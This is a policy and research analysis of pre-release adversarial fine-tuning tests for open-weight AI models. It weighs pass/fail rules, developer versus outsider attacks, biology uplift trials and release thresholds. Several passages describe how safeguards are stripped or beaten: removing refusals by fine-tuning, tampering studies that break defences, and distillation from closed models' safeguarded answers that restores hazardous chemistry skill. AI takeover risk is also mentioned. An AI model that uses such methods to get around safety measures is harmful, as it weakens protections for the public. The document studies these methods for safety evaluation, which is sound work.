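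A law that recognises only passing and failing would hide the difference between a confident result and a doubtful one, because every model that passed would have the same legal right to publication. Suppose 100 models take the test, and determined outsiders could eventually push 20 of them past the threshold. If the test catches 14 of those 20 and fails none of the others, 86 models pass, of which 6 (about 7 per cent) are dangerous. If a weaker test catches only 6 and fails none of the others, 94 pass, of which 14 (about 15 per cent) are dangerous.

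The pass might then change how people behave. A developer with private doubts would find it harder to persuade its investors to accept a slower, staged release. Hosting sites and business customers might treat the pass as an official finding of safety. After an attack, the developer could argue in court that it had done what the law required. Just Security's proposal to make market access depend on passing would give the result this kind of influence, although the proposal is meant to make developers more careful.

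Supporters can reply that even the weaker test in the example blocks some dangerous models, and that without a test developers would release all 20. Developers already publish weights based on their own judgement, often with less evidence than a fine-tuning attack would give them. Legislators could also specify that passing the test does not protect a developer from liability.

Zhang proposes making a pass more informative by having developers specify the attacker before the evaluation, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The specification would cover the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer could then report that a two-person team with a master's degree in biology, $50,000 and six months should not get past the threshold. That claim is narrower than calling the model "safe", and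 later evidence could prove it wrong. Its reliability still depends on how well the developer imitates the team.

### Greenblatt's calculation

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that even a reliable finding of danger would not settle whether to publish a model. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological or similar weapons. He estimates that publishing their weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping them closed behind good safeguards. This is an average over many years without a pandemic and a few with one. He guesses that such models would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected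 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic.

Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million puts the annual damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open release are that large. He still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms at this level of capability, because open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity.

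With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced this total by just one part in 16,000. The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of takeover risk. Someone who put expected deaths at 0.1 per cent of humanity would need a reduction of more than 1 per cent for each year of release, which would be a large effect for published weights to have. Greenblatt adds that the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

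He calls open release at this level "a large tax in blood" and declines to campaign for it, but he advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against it. However, he thinks open release will probably be harmful once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He also expects the balance to shift toward harm once they can speed up the development of new biological weapons.

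Greenblatt's argument therefore counts against a rule that automatically blocks a model for helping amateurs, but he considers it unacceptable for companies not to evaluate their models effectively for this danger. In June 2025 he doubted the existing evaluations and thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that a well-elicited version of o3 was above the thresholds in companies' safety policies. Two months later OpenAI published its comparison of the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. If Greenblatt's doubt was justified, the fact that gpt-oss scored slightly below o3 was weak grounds for reassurance.

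### Remedies that conflict

Defenders of open weights think the rule places too heavy a burden on developers, and sceptics of testing think it is too lenient. Most changes that would satisfy one group would make the other's complaint worse. A more thorough attack gives a more trustworthy result, but fewer developers can afford it. Exempting small teams lowers the burden but leaves their models untested.

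The two groups also disagree about what should happen when the evidence is unclear. An open-weight developer might find, as Anthropic did, that its model is probably below the threshold but that it cannot be sure. The letter's standard of demonstrated harm would let the developer publish the weights, while the standard of proof that Aguirre and Tegmark want would require it to withhold them, perhaps indefinitely.

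One compromise would require developers to run the attack and publish the findings, without setting a pass mark. Developers would not face an automatic ban, and they could not present the result as official permission. But they would still have to pay for the test, and the rule would give the government no power to stop a release when the attack succeeded.

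## Does the developer's attack match what outsiders achieve?

Whether a law sets a pass mark or only requires publication, a developer's test is useful only if it helps predict what outsiders will later do with the model. The question is how close *D*, the developer's best score, comes to *A*(*t*), the best score outsiders reach by a later date *t*. Nobody appears to have published both for a leading open-weight model. The evidence comes instead from experiments on small models, safeguards that failed when other researchers tested them, and a Chinese model released in autumn 2026.

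### Why the scores may differ

A developer has clear advantages over most attackers. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss using what it calls its "field-leading training stack", the software and hardware it uses to train its own models. Its staff knew what data the model had already seen and which training settings suited it, whereas an outsider has to find good settings by trial and error. They also had their own specialist question sets. An attacker with a rented machine and public tools will probably not get as far.

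But the developer has to finish its attack before release, while outsiders can carry on for years. They can use methods invented after the developer's test, and they can learn from stronger models. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that its team used fairly small datasets and basic software around the model.

There are also many more of them. Suppose an attack works only with an unusual combination of data and settings, and each attempt has a probability *q* of hitting on it. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

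1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 40 per cent after 10 independent attempts and 87 per cent after 40. Real attempts are not independent, because people copy each other's methods, so the chance rises more slowly. A single success may still be enough if whoever achieves it publishes the modified model.

The developer also has an interest in passing. A company that has spent millions of dollars on a model and planned its launch gains little from another month of attacks that might push the score over the threshold. Even honest researchers have to judge when a score has levelled off, and they find it easier to conclude that it has when the model is passing.

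### gpt-oss since its release

Outsiders have had 16 months to work on gpt-oss, and many people have downloaded it. The US government's CAISI compared Hugging Face downloads of several open-weight models in the month after each was released. Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 per cent as many downloads as gpt-oss and 10 per cent as many as DeepSeek R1, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1.

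Even so, no outside team seems to have fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm and published its results on OpenAI's biology or cybersecurity tests. Such a study may exist but have received little notice. Anyone who succeeded in biology would also have good reasons not to publish.

Outsiders would have difficulty repeating OpenAI's test exactly, because OpenAI withheld the details of its attack and measured biology capabilities on internal benchmarks. They would have to use other tests, so their scores would not be directly comparable with OpenAI's.

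Cybersecurity is a better starting point because some of the benchmarks are public. On Cybench, which OpenAI used to decide when to stop training, CAISI scored gpt-oss at 49.5, against 46.9 for Anthropic's closed model Opus 4 and 40.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued software flaws, gpt-oss scored 42.2, behind Opus 4 at 66.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking at 50.5. A team that fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking could run the same benchmarks and see how far its model exceeded these scores.

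The lack of published results is weak evidence that OpenAI's forecast was right. Outsiders may have tried and failed, or they may have lost interest because an attacker can now choose from several more capable open-weight models. If *A*(*t*) for gpt-oss stays low because the model is out of date, we learn little about how good the test was.

### How well one attack predicts another

Che and colleagues tested whether a model's vulnerability to some attacks can indicate its vulnerability to others. They used the five prompt attacks in their unlearning experiments to represent attacks that evaluators had not foreseen, and compared the best of these with the better of two fine-tuning attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3 they tested.

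In a harder follow-up check, team members from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied a private prompt attack that their co-authors could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 versions, so the estimate was still usually cautious, but less reliably when most of the team did not know the attack.

The researchers also tried to predict the worst result from any prompt attack using the results of other attacks. With four prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. When the four could include tampering attacks, it rose to 0.83. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59 to 69 per cent.

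This is good evidence that fine-tuning helps to anticipate new prompts, but a release decision for an open-weight model depends on whether one team's fine-tuning results predict another's. The same experiments give mixed evidence on that. Three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses. A developer might therefore learn a lot from a small but varied set of attacks. However, the results for harmful fine-tuning differed from those for the other attacks, and its two variants also differed from each other.

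Of nine fine-tuning attacks on the model treated with the unlearning method TAR, only one raised its score by more than 10 percentage points. A tester who picked one of the nine at random would have had an eight-in-nine chance of missing that attack. TAR also impaired the model's fluency, so the example is mainly a warning against relying on a single attack.

All 65 versions came from one model with 8 billion weights, about a fifteenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. The attacks in their study also used at most 16 training steps, far fewer than a determined attacker could run.

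### When other researchers test a safeguard

Research on tamper-resistant safeguards comes closest to directly comparing developers' attacks with outsiders' attacks. A team trains a model to withstand harmful fine-tuning, attacks it and reports how long its safeguards lasted. Other researchers then attack the same model.

Outsiders have usually attacked defences against fine-tuning much more effectively than the original teams. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams test them. The original teams therefore overestimated durability by a factor of roughly ten or more.

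An early example is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues. They re-examined two published defences and found that small changes to the original tests, such as shuffling the training data, could make a safeguard fail. The developers had attacked their own defences, but under conditions that happened to favour the defence.

Hossain and colleagues tried to make such tests harder to pass by luck. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, five of them with added defences. For each attack on each model, they searched through 40 trials for the settings that did the most harm. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

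The researchers discarded any result where tampering had cut the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search sometimes favoured models that complied with every request but had lost much of their ability. A crude attack can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, and a developer that measured only compliance might block a release unnecessarily.

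Which attack looks worst may also depend on the benchmark used to measure harmfulness. Scores on three other safety benchmarks rose along with scores on the main one, but the correlations were only between 0.54 and 0.71.

These studies matter most for a developer that relies on its safeguards surviving release, because it should expect outsiders to break them much sooner than its own tests suggest. In its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI avoided this problem by removing nearly all the refusals itself, so later attackers can hardly do better on that part. They could still do better than OpenAI at adding dangerous skills, which *TamperBench* does not measure.

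### Restoring what the developer left out

Some developers try to limit dangerous ability by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. This should make an outsider's task harder, because fine-tuning then has to teach the model something new.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted harmful fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training withstood. The filtering did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated tasks.

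In computing terms, however, that is a small attack. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 processor running at 40 per cent of the maximum speed assumed earlier would finish in about nine hours, for less than $20. A professional team could afford thousands of times as much computing but would have more trouble finding enough relevant text, so the protection depends mainly on how scarce the missing data is.

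O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their own models, and outside testing has weakened similar claims before. Their result is more promising than most because their models never learned the dangerous knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards tended to hide knowledge the model still had. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls filtering training data one of the most durable defences available now, but notes that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied through a search tool. OpenAI gave the fine-tuned gpt-oss a browser, so its test covered at least part of that risk.

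The success of filtering in this experiment is consistent with OpenAI's finding that halving gpt-oss's biology data made no substantial difference. A model can still learn a fact from half the documents that contain it, but not if a filter has removed them all.

The results were less reassuring for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting sequences from viruses outside its training data. It also became slightly able to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

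Outsiders therefore restored some of what the developers had left out, though a model that scores 0.6 is far from a practical tool. The two studies use models and measures too different to give a general rate of recovery. Both suggest that a developer's result depends heavily on the data it uses in the attack. A low score after fine-tuning on a small dataset may accurately reflect what attackers with similar data could achieve, but badly underestimate what a specialist laboratory with much more data could do.

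### Learning from stronger models

An attacker doesn't have to collect all the data by hand. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, showed that open-weight models can gain dangerous ability from the answers of closed models whose safeguards are working normally. They tested this on hazardous chemistry and measured how much of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model the fine-tuning closed:

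gap recovered = (*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

The attack's fine-tuning closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the weaker open-weight model's original score and the score of the stronger model with no restrictions. Training directly on harmful material worked better, so the closed model's safeguards reduced the gain but did not prevent it.

The gain grew with the ability of the closed model and with the amount of data. This is a particular problem for a test before release, because *A*(*t*) can rise whenever a company releases a better closed model. If an open-weight model scores 20 on a dangerous task and the best closed model would score 70 without restrictions, recovering 40 per cent of the gap would bring the open-weight model to 40. If a closed model released a year later would score 90, the same recovery rate would bring the open-weight model to 48, although its published weights have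 not changed.

OpenAI partly anticipated this by training gpt-oss on material from o3 and a forerunner. Few outsiders in August 2025 had comparable access to a strong model without refusals. But attackers can now learn from closed models much stronger than o3, so OpenAI has lost part of its advantage.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also found a problem with grading that affects any comparison between *D* and *A*(*t*). A common method marks written answers against a checklist of important technical details. When they inserted mistakes into good answers, this method lowered the score for only 10.5 per cent of the mistakes. A method that compared each stage of an answer with reference answers caught 50.9 per cent. It also agreed with human experts 88 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the checklist. If a developer and an outside team use different graders, one team may appear to have made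 the model more dangerous only because its grader was more generous.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, published an unusual comparison of an open-weight model with a version it did not release. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end. The company announced the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November.

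According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further, though nobody at the company had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the difference on an internal test using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the target run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open-weight models.

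| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. They also put the released model slightly below DeepSeek's, which the unfiltered version would have overtaken. That fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

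In December AISI tested the released model on three new cyber ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before. Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model by December.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the easiest range, a small company network with antivirus software and other basic protections, Kimi completed all 23 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. In a harder version, where the model started outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Neither completed the hardest range, which had no known weakness, in 12 attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved that range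 in every run they completed.

With samples this small, three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and two successes with about 3 to 56 per cent. The cyber ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how well the model would do against a company that monitors its network.

AISI's result neither confirms nor contradicts Moonshot's figures, because the two tests measured different skills. Moonshot tested whether the model could write an exploit for a given flaw, while AISI tested whether it could work its way through a network and did not cover exploit development. AISI also compared the released Kimi with a closed model, whereas Moonshot compared it with the unfiltered version. A network test of both the released and unfiltered versions could have shown whether the cuts affected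 that skill.

Earlier results for Kimi K3 show how much the choice of test can matter. NIST reports that in a July evaluation by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to make the target run code of the model's choosing, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, which had the same goal. If a developer had reported the first result before release and outsiders had reported the second afterwards, it would have looked as though someone had made the model far more dangerous.

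Neither Moonshot's nor AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro involved adversarial fine-tuning. AISI ran the model as released through Moonshot's API and had no refusals to remove, because Kimi attempted every task. Both results are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could do with the weights. The unfiltered version shows that a model built on the same base can reach at least 90.5 per cent with the right data. Adversarial fine-tuning would measure how easily an outsider could recover those 9.5 points.

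The improvement from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro may be more worrying than the effect of the cuts. Kimi K3 was already an open-weight model, and further training raised its score on Moonshot's test from 33.3 per cent to 81 per cent even without the security data. Few outsiders could have done the same, because Moonshot has far more expertise and computing power than most of them. But the result supports what Wallace and colleagues suspected, that better general training would improve a model's hacking more than training on a few hundred security puzzles. It also resembles a case that METR said OpenAI had left out, in which an attacker starts from a model that someone else has improved for legitimate purposes. Testers who ran only a short attack on Kimi K3 before its release could easily have missed most of this potential.

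### The type of attacker

How well a developer's attack predicts later attacks therefore depends on who carries them out. The table compares a test like OpenAI's with the four kinds of actor that Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish. These comparisons are estimates based on each group's resources, because no experiment has tested them directly.

| Actor | Likely result compared with the developer's | Main reason |
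|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Lower, until someone shares a better version | They don't modify weights but can download modified models |
| Skilled developers | Usually lower | They have a single machine and public tools |
| Professional teams | Higher in some areas | They can retrain the whole model and build better software around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Higher, given enough time | They have private data and computing power like a developer's |

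Model size affects skilled developers most. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of 35 H100 processors, before any training began. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly predicts that the risk of harmful modification at the frontier will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Ordinary users can still benefit from those actors' work, though the largest models are also expensive to run.

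Using a model through an API is much cheaper. Faisal reports that each successful Kimi run on AISI's ranges cost around $42. If failed runs cost about the same, one success, including the failures, would cost roughly $140 on the easiest range and $420 on the harder version. An attacker who wanted those skills would not need a seven-figure budget or any fine-tuning.

These four groups are broad, and two teams in the same group may have very different chances of success. Zhang therefore describes attackers by six separate attributes. Applied to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, they show which parts of its threat model were specific:

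| Attribute | OpenAI's assumed attacker |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skilled, with knowledge of machine learning |
| Prior knowledge of the field | Able to collect data on harmful subjects |
| Organisational capacity | Not specified |
| Operational infrastructure | Strong training infrastructure |
| Financial capacity | For example, a seven-figure sum for computing |
| Time horizon | Not specified |

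The two gaps make the forecast hard to check. If an outside team got a much higher score from gpt-oss after two years of work, OpenAI could reasonably reply that it never meant to imitate such a long effort, and a critic could reasonably answer that the threat model didn't exclude it.

How many attempts a test should count also depends on the attacker's time and money. Zhang asks whether success within five attempts or within 100 better reflects what a given attacker can sustain. The number chosen can change the result considerably. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each professional security challenge when it tested gpt-oss, but estimated that the model would need 367 to score 75 per cent.

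Few developers describe their assumed attackers in this much detail. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of 12 companies as of April 2026. Magic's policy was one of the most specific. It covers whether a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate could break critical infrastructure after three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all.

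Most of the companies that have published detailed descriptions keep their leading models closed. Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published any, although they have the least control over who uses their models. Without a description, nobody can tell whether an outsider's later result shows that a developer's test failed.

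## What counts as passing

Even if the test attack is as strong as any outsider's, it produces only a benchmark score, which is a proxy for real harm. Someone has to decide whether that score is too high for release. The score means little until the developer compares it with a fixed threshold or with the abilities of models that people can already use.

### Benchmark scores and laboratory work

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High capability in biology depends on whether a model meaningfully helps novices. The tests of gpt-oss instead measured how well the model answered questions. In 2025 researchers began to check how closely a model's performance on such questions is related to how much it helps novices.

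Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial so far, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. A group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers switched off.

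Participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received no protocols or technical instruction and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

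The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though that difference just missed statistical significance. More people in the AI group also reached each intermediate step, for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

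Results were very different for tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices using AI beat experts using only the internet, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes a question. On many of the tasks, the novices would have scored higher by submitting the model's own answer.

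Versions of four of the eight benchmarks in that study also appeared in SecureBio's tests of the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The two studies used largely the same generation of models, which greatly improved novices' benchmark answers but did not measurably change how many people finished the laboratory work.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory result. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16 per cent.

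The forecasters also thought that laboratory success was only loosely connected to harm. After they learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, they would put the chance at 0.7 per cent, roughly double their original estimate.

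### How much reassurance the trial gives

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it almost two times in three. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, and cite OpenAI's gpt-oss paper as an example of such an estimate. The trial's participants used ordinary chat products after four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

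Poor laboratory technique explains only part of the failure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a study of the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right DNA fragments, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

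Choosing fragments needs no manual skill, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, think inexperience was never much of a safeguard, since the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Their evidence is their own years of laboratory work, which is weaker than a trial, but the transcripts partly support their view.

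A regulator that blocked every model scoring above experts on biology benchmarks would have blocked models that barely helped novices in mid-2025. But passing every model whose trial found no significant effect would let some harmful models through. It seems sensible to treat a low benchmark score as fairly good evidence of safety and a high score as a reason to look further.

But low scores have become rare. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the trial writes that companies used to help rule out danger by showing that models did worse than experts on benchmarks, but that models now beat experts on most of them. The post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for models released in between, but only for releases that a company can to some degree reverse. If a trial finds a closed model more dangerous than expected, the company can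 tighten its safeguards, but a developer of open weights would need the result before publishing.

A team of four took more than a year to set up and run Active Site's trial. It cost $1.9 million, about 45 per cent of what it probably cost to train gpt-oss-120b. Testing an extra model adds little to the cost once the participants are in place, so developers could share a trial. Testing the worst case, however, would mean giving dozens of novices a model that its developer had deliberately retrained for harm, and an ethics board might well refuse to approve that.

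### Comparing a new model with its rivals

If a regulator accepts benchmark scores because it has nothing better, a marginal pass mark would permit a release that adds little to what people can already do. Fine-tuning only the new model, and not the existing models it is compared with, makes the comparison unfair.

Let *D* again be the new model's score after the developer's attack. Let *R* be the best rival's score without fine-tuning, and *R\** its score after an attack just as thorough. Then

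measured addition = *D* − *R*

true addition = *D* − *R\**

The measured figure is too high by *R\** − *R*, the amount the rival would have gained from the attack. If the new model scores 50, and the rival scores 44 as tested but would have scored 51 under attack, the new model appears to add six points when it adds nothing. The error makes the new model look more dangerous than it is, so the rule becomes stricter than its drafters intended.

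Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival to gpt-oss. They argue that because most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, a rival that still scored higher really was more capable. They also compared the released gpt-oss, without its browser, to the other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival scored about as well or better. That comparison treats the models more equally, but it cannot show which would gain most from an attack.

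Their comparison with o3 has the opposite bias. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. Outsiders could not download the non-refusing version. If o3's safeguards would have stopped some attackers, the comparison overstated what was already available and so understated what gpt-oss added.

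This second error may have been small in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. But benchmark questions are mostly harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and models seldom refuse them, so the figure probably overstates an attacker's chances of getting past the safeguards.

One remedy is to attack the rival models as hard as the new one. With four rivals, a developer would have to run five attacks instead of one, which a small developer could hardly afford. A public body could instead fine-tune the leading open-weight model once and let every developer use the score. Developers would then have to run a similar attack on their own models to keep the comparison even.

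### Four releases of three points each

Even with a perfectly fair comparison, small additions would still accumulate. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 after fine-tuning and the danger threshold is 60. A marginal rule allows any release that scores no more than four points above the best model already available. An absolute rule allows any release that scores below 60. Developers then publish five models, one after another.

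| Release | Score after fine-tuning | Change from the best earlier model | Marginal rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | +3 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 56 | +3 | Pass | Pass |
| Third | 59 | +3 | Pass | Pass |
| Fourth | 62 | +3 | Pass | Fail |
| Fifth | 61 | −1 | Pass | Fail |

Under the marginal rule, all five models pass, even though the fourth crosses the threshold. No developer has done anything that looks reckless, since each model added three points or fewer. At one release a quarter, the whole margin would be gone within a year. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk because a series of releases, each adding little, could reach High capability or the even more serious level OpenAI calls Critical.

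The absolute rule stops the fourth model if its developer is subject to the rule. Suppose instead that the developer works in a country without such a rule and publishes the model. A developer who does have to comply then builds the fifth model, which is slightly less dangerous than the fourth, and the rule blocks it. Attackers lose nothing, since they can download the fourth model, but researchers and businesses lose whatever the fifth would have offered them. The developer that followed the law also loses customers to the one that did not have to.

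A government still has reasons to block the fifth model. The model might be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or less prone to inventing facts, none of which shows up in a benchmark score. A government that gives up its threshold after one foreign release also lets other countries' least careful developers set its standard. But blocking the model is mostly symbolic unless it differs from the older one in some way that matters to an attacker.

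A rule could combine a relative and an absolute threshold by measuring every release against the best open-weight model on a fixed date. If that model scores 50 and the total allowance is ten points, any release scoring above 60 fails, however small its increase over the previous release. This is equivalent to an absolute threshold of 60 until the authorities update the date. If they move it forward every year, small increases can accumulate again.

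*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves this to judgement. It recommends that developers periodically review whether the trend across releases has changed the appropriate threshold, which could rise as society's defences improve or fall if capabilities grow faster than those defences. This is more realistic than a fixed number, but a developer that has already trained its model has an incentive to be optimistic about the defences.

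### How the reference point moved

The fine-tuned gpt-oss's scores against o3 were reassuring only because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. But OpenAI treats all three models in its newer GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the fastest and most economical, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 9 July 2026). If a developer repeated the 2025 test with GPT-5.6 as the reference, its model could score below GPT-5.6 and still be well above High.

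If o3 remained the reference, the logic would still hold for models that score below it. A model that scored higher might or might not cross the threshold, because o3 is somewhere below the threshold and OpenAI has not published the criteria that would show how far below, as METR complained.

High capability also has different consequences for closed and open models. OpenAI still sells GPT-5.6, but relies on safeguards. Classifiers monitor its two larger models, Sol and Terra, and can interrupt an unsafe answer. OpenAI also scans certain conversations automatically and restricts the most sensitive abilities to trusted defenders. It used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on any harmful request. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any such system. A legal pass mark of "below High" would therefore forbid publishing weights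 at a level of ability that companies already sell through an API.

How soon that matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks, so open-weight models would reach the level of GPT-5.6 between November 2026 and February 2027. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June, which fits that range. The lag in biology may be quite different. The estimate also compares models as their developers supply them, so a well-chosen round of fine-tuning could shorten the lag.

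The best closed model is a poor pass mark because open-weight models usually trail it. A rule that approved any open-weight model no more capable than the best closed one would approve nearly all of them, however dangerous both kinds had become. The relevant comparison is with what an attacker can obtain, which includes a closed model's capabilities only to the extent that its safeguards fail.

The lag also differs greatly between skills, which a single figure doesn't show. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was close to the leading American models in general performance. But in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, it never managed to run its own code on a target. The assessment includes ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given a software flaw.

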